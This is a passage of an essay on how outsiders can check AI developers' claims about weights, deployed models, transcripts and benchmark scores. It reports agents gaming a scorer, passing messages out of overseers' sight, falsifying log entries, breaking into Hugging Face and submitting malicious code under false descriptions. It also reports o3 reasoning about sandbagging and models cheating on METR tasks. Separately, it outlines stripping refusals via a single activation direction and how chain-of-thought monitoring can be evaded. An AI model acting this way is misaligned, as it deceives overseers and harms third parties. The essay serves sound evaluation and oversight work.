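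An auditor who receives only the finished files is in the same position as the public. She would do better to supervise the training, because she might then be able to confirm that nobody had planted a backdoor. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 for some restricted kinds of problem. Similarly, retraining removed sandbagging that investigators had not identified.

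### Whether the released model is the one people use

Even examining the weights thoroughly is of little use to customers if the company runs a different model on its servers. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the American startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. Outsiders who downloaded it could not reproduce his scores. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model Shumer said he had built it on.

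Shumer blamed a faulty upload and offered some testers a private online version, which did better. Users then noticed that this version sometimes called itself Claude and suspected that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's model. Shumer's partner company, Glaive, denied this but later admitted that a bug in its testing code had inflated some of the original scores. Outsiders had found the problem within days by testing the public weights, but they had no comparable way to establish what the private service was running.

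When a model's weights are public, anyone can test statistically whether a service's answers match the model's. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin gave the same prompts to the downloaded weights and to the service, then tested whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. In the summer of 2024, they checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. The providers may have compressed the model to save money or changed its settings, so they were not necessarily cheating.

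A provider can make cheating harder to detect by substituting another model only some of the time. The test measures the distance D between the average features of the two sets of answers. If the provider uses the wrong model for a randomly chosen share q of requests, the distance falls to qD, and the number of answers needed to detect the substitution grows roughly as 1/q². If one request in ten goes to the wrong model, the tester needs about 100 times as many answers as with full substitution. Will Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text-only tests are poor at detecting both this kind of mixing and compressed copies of the right model. A customer may therefore remain unsure unless the provider offers cryptographic proof of which model answered.

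CAISI faced the same difficulty when it tested GLM-5.2. It ran a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version, and it warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders have no reference copy to compare with the service.

### When release defeats the claim

Releasing weights can also make a true safeguard claim false. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban the people responsible, but these protections don't come with the weights. For example, if Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 so that people could check its safeguards, it would also release the less restricted Mythos 5.1, which is the same model.

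The weights include the refusal behavior a model learned in training, but users can remove it. Andy Arditi and colleagues described one method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with refusal. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity in that direction, it largely stopped refusing. This worked on 13 open models without retraining. Because of methods like this, CAISI treats its own safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

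Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open model are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). That is a little too strong, since safeguards still stop people who don't bother to remove them. But a claim that safeguards prevent misuse has to hold even when someone tries to remove them.

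More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open models increase transparency and let people discover and fix vulnerabilities. The tests of GLM-5.2 suggest they are right about discovering vulnerabilities. Fixing them is harder than in ordinary software, because the people most likely to misuse a model have no reason to install a safer version and, as UK AISI points out, the developer can't withdraw the old one.

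A developer who plans to release weights therefore needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss through adversarial retraining. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it to solve security challenges with a set of programming tools.

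The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open models but was not a substantial advance on what was already available. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method before the release, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. They did not repeat the experiment, so their review supports its design more than its results. The result is also only an estimate of the worst case, because it shows what OpenAI's own researchers could get out of gpt-oss with the methods of 2025, and someone with better methods might get more.

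Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. If someone gets much more, that will refute the claim, but OpenAI won't be able to recall any copies of the model. The worst-case test is most useful before release, when only the developer and the people it gives access to can run it.

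## Transcripts and logs: why a complete record still needs investigators

A researcher can use a model's weights to find out what the model might do, but she needs transcripts to learn what it did on a particular day and how. Developers publish so few transcripts that much of what outsiders know about reading them comes from academic benchmarks.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and published all the logs, which total about 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They searched the logs with a language model, which looked for transcripts that matched a written description, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

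The investigators' findings changed the meaning of several scores. In eight cases on a web-research benchmark, an agent found a ready-made answer online instead of working it out. On two other benchmarks, some agents typed in plausible results to get past the automatic checks. Agents booking flights sometimes used the wrong credit card, which affects an accuracy score in the same way as a harmless mistake. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so it may not have been at fault.

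Kapoor and colleagues also had to throw out some of their own results. They had used a ready-made agent program that came with τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, and its worked examples included real test questions. The team noticed this only when they analyzed the logs, after they had paid for the runs.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went through the same benchmark task by task. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, had language models judge whether the failing answers were correct, and then checked each task themselves. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine were inconsistent with the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

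The usual score on τ-Bench is the share of tasks that an agent completes every time it tries, here five times out of five. Across 13 models, this score averaged 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, so the average on the faulty half was about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Dropping tasks that almost every agent failed was bound to raise the average, so the manual checks are better evidence that those tasks were faulty. So is the fact that Cuadron and colleagues had separately found many of the same faults.

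These are successes for reading logs, but less clearly for releasing them. Kapoor's team was reading logs from its own runs, and several of its members also worked on the second study. They knew the tests and had the complete files.

Kirgis and colleagues think log readers need a method as well as the files. The reader should first decide what she is looking for, then check that the log includes everything the agent was told, since an action may look like cheating only because an instruction is missing. She should write down how to recognize the behavior and test that description against human judgments on transcripts she did not use to develop it. If she is looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, she should put more effort into catching every case than into avoiding false alarms, which are easy to dismiss. If she wants to know how often something happens, both kinds of error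 matter.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Reading the logs of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was much harder. OpenAI gave three outsiders access: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26.

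On July 8, OpenAI started experiments in which tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they shared a service for installing software, and some found that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and by July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the exercise requires. These agents worked together to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

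The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said its agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had already traced roughly 17,600 actions on its own systems, but a list of actions is poor evidence of motive. The transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning.

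The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The two sides had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the behavior. OpenAI set the period at June 26 to July 13. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report.

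In return, the investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments, because agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages among them.

### What the files left out

Each transcript came with an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. Without them, it was hard to tell which of two agents had acted first. The investigators therefore looked for places where an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the rest. If an agent saw the time t₁ at step k₁ and t₂ at step k₂, their estimate for a step k in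 between was:

t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from neighboring ones. Half of the roughly 139,000 estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and compared those with their estimates. An outsider with the same files could have done everything except this comparison, which required OpenAI's help.

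The choice of transcripts was a bigger problem. The investigators had about 285 for their first two visits, and learned only on the second that OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

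For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely writer of six more. One miss in a sample of 100 gives 95% confidence that the agents in the dataset wrote at least about 95% of the messages. Some of the agents' activity was still missing, often because an agent's software environment had reset and wiped its recent history. The investigators estimated they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

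Each visit changed the report substantially:

| Visit | New material | Findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | An explanation of how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts | A basic picture of the board, and evidence that most of the activity was missing |
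| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier ones | The order of events in the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of falsified entries |

The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Publishing hashes of the files would not have exposed these entries.

The record also lacked context, some of which the investigators got from the nine OpenAI researchers they questioned in depth. The agents wrote at length about a second model that would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never ran such a check, and nobody could have learned that from the agents' reasoning. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers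 on the board. The investigators also misread the name "PHASEONE" as a stage in one of the agents' projects until the third visit, when they learned that it referred to an agent.

### AI agents as readers

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and there were 1,300 transcripts.

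The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. The total was ten times what Kapoor and colleagues paid to run all their experiments. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

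The reading agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reading agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second reading agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

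Nearly all the reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught none of the reading agents lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The same doubt arises when Claude reviews Claude's test runs, although in this case GPT-5.6 Sol had a known part in the attack.

Kirgis and colleagues considered the objection that AI readers are as unreliable as the agents they read about. They replied that looking for one specified behavior in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. A general search for deception missed the falsified entries, while a later search for those entries turned up 96 transcripts. But this narrower search also missed some cases the investigators knew about, and someone had to think of running it. The investigators ran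 twelve such searches and did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of them.

### OpenAI's terms and the investigators' defense

The Indian Express complains that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and confined it to the week of the attack. The agreed period was actually 18 days, but almost all the material dated from July 7 or later. The investigators could not examine agents' use of unsanctioned message boards since May or their continued break-ins into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. They also could not ask whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. Mother Jones objects on similar grounds to the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November.

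The investigators provide some of the best evidence for the critics. They write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that these considerations affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

The investigators still stand by their claims and conclusions on the seven questions. OpenAI twice invited them back, gave them more data on request, and raised the limits on their use of its models so that they could work faster. Their report opens by stating that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The terms were also looser than before. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published post.

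The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little reason to think that it softened the answers much. Control over the questions is a more serious worry, because a company that can rule out a subject can prevent unwelcome findings about it without editing the investigator's report.

According to The Decoder, METR had published its view that a full investigation requires running the models involved, trying to reproduce the behavior, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. METR expects this to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators could interview staff, but they could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either.

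### What a public release would have changed

If OpenAI had also published the transcripts and the board entries on August 26, outsiders could have read them with models from other companies, which had played no part in the attack. With months instead of six days, they could have followed up the searches that the investigators had no time to finish. They could also have pursued questions outside the agreed seven without worrying whether OpenAI would invite them back. Even a reader with only a few hundred dollars to spend could have checked a single transcript against the report's account of it.

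Outsiders could have tested whether the release was complete, because the message board and the transcripts are overlapping records of the same events. If OpenAI had published the board with only the first 285 transcripts, anyone able to trace messages to their writers could have discovered that most of the activity was missing. This test would have been impossible with the transcripts alone.

But an outsider who found the gap could only have complained about it. Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of what they still needed and eventually got most of it, including the transcripts that revealed the falsified entries. With only the released material, outsiders would also have had to make the same guesses about training, with no researchers to correct their misreadings. Release would mainly have let people test the investigators' conclusions, and it would have been a poor substitute for being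 able to request more files.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

The conclusion about the agents' motives depends on their chains of thought, which may not reflect what actually drove their behavior. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Their measure of faithfulness was, in essence:

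F = (answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (answers that switched to the hint)

When an outside influence affected a model's answer, the transcript mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. A transcript that mentions no influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none. At the 25% rate, and assuming no false mentions, such a transcript lowers a 50% suspicion of outside influence only to 43% (0.75 / 1.75).

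However, a model can easily use a hint of this kind without thinking it through. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the model struggled to hide what it was doing from someone reading that reasoning, unless it had substantial help. An attack that takes days of planning is much more like these tasks than like a multiple-choice question, which is a good reason to take the agents' reasoning seriously.

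Training can make chains of thought less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. When they penalized the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

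Their own 2026 evidence on this point is mildly reassuring. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their written reasoning found none, though the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and many wanted to change the record of their actions. But the search relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and an agent good at such manipulation might not have written down its plan.

Reasoning can also be honest but hard to follow. In several places, the investigators paraphrased an agent's reasoning and marked words whose meaning they had to guess. They left out one passage because they were too unsure of its meaning. Readers of a public release would have had the same trouble, and often more without the surrounding messages.

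Transcripts are therefore better evidence of sandbagging than of its absence. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasons that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" because it will be penalized for doing too well. That is strong evidence that the model considered sandbagging, and the final answer alone could not have provided it. A transcript without such a passage is much weaker evidence that a model tried its best. Even explicit statements can mislead, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5's remarks about being in a simulation.

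### Why some of the record has to stay private

Parts of the Hugging Face files would be dangerous or unfair to publish. The agents used stolen credentials and found working ways into other organizations' systems, and some of the companies involved had not been publicly linked to the incident. Logs of ordinary use can contain customers' personal details. Published transcripts may also include solutions to test problems, which can contaminate the training data of later models.

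Outside evaluators can also have secrets to protect, since a developer that sees a private test can prepare its next model for it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of proprietary AI, uses the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs information the other wants to keep private. Kirgis and colleagues think that anonymizing logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them would address most objections to sharing.

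OpenAI justified some redactions by citing intellectual property rather than the protection of victims or the public. It allowed the investigators to publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. It also removed details of the transcripts' length and of how it had trained the main model.

A reader can't tell whether a gap in a released file hides a stolen password, a trade secret or something embarrassing. An investigator who has seen the original can at least say whether the gap matters. For example, Wijk and colleagues first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board. They thought this was too high, and their final estimate is 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers have to take the researchers' word for it.

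## Evaluation data and published measurements

Few people will read the transcripts of a safety test, so developers usually report the result as a score, which condenses hundreds or thousands of runs into one number. A score is much easier to check than the transcripts, but it can mislead in three ways. The developer may have calculated it wrongly, the test may not measure what the developer says it measures, or the result may not support the developer's conclusion about safety.

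| Question about the score | Files that help to answer it | How far release can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company compute it correctly? | The model's answers, the scoring rule and the test settings | Almost completely |
| Does the test measure what it claims to? | The test questions, the answer key, transcripts and the training data | Partly, with expert readers |
| Does the result support the safety conclusion? | Results of related tests, and any threshold the company set in advance | Seldom |

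Anyone who recomputes a score still has to assume that the answers came from the right model at the right settings. That assumption was false for Astra's HealthBench figures. A cryptographic proof that the company computed the score as stated could remove some of this doubt, but it would not help with the other two questions.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that a version of the model had scored 1,417 on LMArena, the second-highest rating on the site. LMArena shows its users two answers from unnamed models, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into ratings. If one model's rating is d points above another's, it should win this share of their comparisons:

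1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Meta's previous large model, Llama 3.1 405B, had a rating of 1,268, so the new one should have beaten it about 70% of the time.

People who downloaded Meta's Maverick found that it wrote quite differently from the version on LMArena. Meta's announcement had described the tested version as experimental and tuned for conversation, but many readers missed this. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the users' prompts, both answers and the votes, and readers could see long, chatty answers full of emojis beating plainer ones. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena rated it.

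The 1,417 score was calculated correctly, but it belonged to a different model from the one Meta released. It also measured which answers people liked rather than which were right. The comparisons were good evidence of this second problem because readers needed no training to see what the voters were rewarding.

But they could not show how many other versions Meta had tried. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. LMArena disputed parts of the study. The best of several scores is partly luck. If 27 versions were equally good and chance varied their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A reader would need to know about the other 26 versions to correct for this.

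### Errors in the answer key

Most tests of ability rely on an answer key instead of votes, and the key may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python programs. A model has to repair or extend the program, and automatic tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after 93 software developers helped screen out bad problems.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of all 500. The share across all 500 may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but it is probably well below 59.4%, because OpenAI chose the problems that looked most suspicious.

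If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that always wrote correct code would score about 84%. The best models were already close to 81%. A model can pass a test that requires an unstated name if it has memorized the original solution, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability.

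Any experienced programmer could have found the faulty tests, because the problems, tests and original solutions were all public. Some outsiders found related flaws. In *UTBoost* (2025), Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests and found 345 wrong solutions that had passed the official tests for two versions of SWE-bench. Correcting these affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard. The team could do this because the benchmark's organizers publish the models' solutions as well as the questions.

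This is a success for release, but repeating it would take a lot of work. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems, or more than 800 reviews in total. It recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI, but later in 2026 it audited that test and found flaws there too. Outsiders can read only 731 of the 1,865 problems in SWE-bench Pro, because Scale AI keeps the rest private to prevent models from learning them.

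FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI, which had made only about a dozen of the original 350 public. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Ordinary mathematicians had no chance to find most of these errors because they couldn't see the problems. Apart from Epoch and the problems' authors and reviewers, the main party with access was OpenAI, which had paid for most of the problems.

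Even a dozen public problems might have revealed the errors if Epoch had chosen them at random. In a set where 42% of problems have errors, the chance that twelve random problems are all sound is 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. But an institute will naturally publish its most carefully checked problems, and only a specialist could find a mistake in one.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a success, even when nobody disputes the questions or the answer key. METR had to decide this when it measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

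A time horizon is a length of task. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task in its collection, has the model attempt them all, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half.

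Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care METR took in building its tasks but calls the graph's premise flawed. One task, writing code to process payments, took human experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. People can reasonably doubt whether human completion time is the right measure of how hard a task is for a machine. The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol arises even if one accepts that measure.

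The model sometimes cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose it attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (4 out of 7) if the evaluator drops the runs where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so this choice alone can decide whether tasks of that length fall within the model's time horizon.

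METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The strictest count gave the lowest figure, and METR called none of them robust. The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few very long tasks. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the tasks that support the curve.

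Each way of counting can be defended. A customer who wants work done as she asked should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model could achieve if it ignored its instructions has less reason to count it that way, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Dropping the runs where the model cheated treats them as missing evidence, which is misleading if the model cheats mostly on tasks it could not otherwise do.

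If a safety policy imposed stricter controls on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would face them under two of the three ways of counting cheating. If METR published every run, outsiders could recompute all three figures and argue about which runs were cheating. They would still have to choose how to count those runs, much as the 29 teams analyzing red cards had to choose which variables to adjust for. The policy could avoid some of this disagreement by specifying how to count cheating before anyone knew the results.

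### What OpenAI's perplexity figures measure

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well the company's base models predict text. Companies usually keep such figures secret. A base model is a model that has been pretrained to predict enormous amounts of data but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

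A base model reads a text token by token and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −3.22, so the log-perplexity is 3.22 / 4, or about 0.80. A better model would have given these tokens higher probabilities, which would lower the log-perplexity.

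Perplexity is e raised to this power, here about 2.2. It expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains that a model that narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The corresponding log-perplexities are about 2.3 and 0.

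OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It says that important abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared once its models got below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematical results. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. (This is the geometric mean, which suits probabilities that multiply together.)

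Outsiders could analyze the figures straight away. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one, so if he is right, the timing of those abilities depends heavily on whether the acceleration is real.

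The figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of its training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Because neither the code nor the base models are public, an outsider can recompute the slopes of METR's lines but none of the points on the graph.

### Objections to the graph and to the measure

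The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies trends in AI, is concerned that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

He also notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's negative logarithms for a file of code add up to 800. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.80. With 900 tokens and the same total, it rises to 0.89, although the model predicts the file as well as before. Such a change could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden. Somebody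 with the code could measure the effect in minutes.

Model size also affects the shape of a graph plotted by release date. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, from 2026. A company that releases several smaller models and then a big one will produce a sharp drop on the graph, even if its methods have been improving steadily. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI doing the research.

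A more basic objection is that log-perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. thezvi points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over that period, mostly through training after pretraining and through learning to reason at length. A safety rule based only on log-perplexity would have treated GPT-5.2 much like GPT-4. Pachocki concedes the general point. His list of weaknesses, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, notes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity.

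He also concedes that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. It can't reach zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict all code. Near the minimum, a small improvement in the score might mean a large jump in ability.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) use mathematical proofs about Transformers, the design behind most language models, to argue that perplexity can be an unsuitable way to choose between models. Suppose, for example, that only two tokens are possible at each step. One model always gives the right token a probability of 0.55, so its best guess is always correct and its log-perplexity is 0.60. A second model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.10 the other time. It guesses wrong once in ten, but its log-perplexity is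 lower, at 0.24, because it is much more confident when it is right.

The choice of text matters too. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 kinds of English text and code, rather than assume that results on one kind would apply to the others. OpenAI's figures all come from one company's code, and Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

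Pachocki argues that log-perplexity stays useful while other measures go out of date. The tests people used for GPT-2 were of little use by GPT-4, whereas any base model can predict the same file. This is a good reason to publish log-perplexity alongside other results. Comparisons are most trustworthy between base models from one company that share a tokenizer. Log-perplexity doesn't show which dangerous abilities will appear at a given score. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance that hacking and mathematical skills would emerge where they did.

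### How Microsoft got a comparable figure

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR had only OpenAI's own figures to work with, but Microsoft was able to produce a new one. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that its model MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's private code, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, which uses the same tokenizer. OpenAI had given Microsoft permission to use the code, and Suleyman called this access "a special case".

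He was right to. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and most companies that might want to check OpenAI's figures are its competitors. Suleyman suggested that other comparisons might need a different test set, and a measure called bits per byte. This divides the model's total uncertainty by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

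Measuring in bits per byte solves the tokenizer problem. In the earlier example, 0.80 with 1,000 tokens and 0.89 with 900 would give the same result. But companies would still need a text that all of them could use and none had trained on.

Microsoft's result shows that a second company can run the test and get a plausible figure. But Microsoft reported only on its own models, so the result doesn't confirm any figure for OpenAI's. Checking the 0.76 would require both the private code and the base model that OpenAI says achieved that score. An independent examiner could run the test inside OpenAI without taking a copy of either.

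Checking the score would become more important if developers used it to set limits. Pachocki proposes that they agree on limits, based partly on log-perplexity, and not pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he has not set a first limit or a date. A company already has a motive to make its score look low. A limit would also give it a motive to make the score look high enough to be allowed to continue, for instance by leaving much of its code out of pretraining and adding it in a later stage. A private test set would not prevent that, so an examiner would also have to see how the company trained the model.

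### Why some questions need a keeper

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the model's team preferred private code to public benchmarks for testing because of contamination. This was a good reason to keep the code private, since training data from the internet often contain public test questions or close variants of them.

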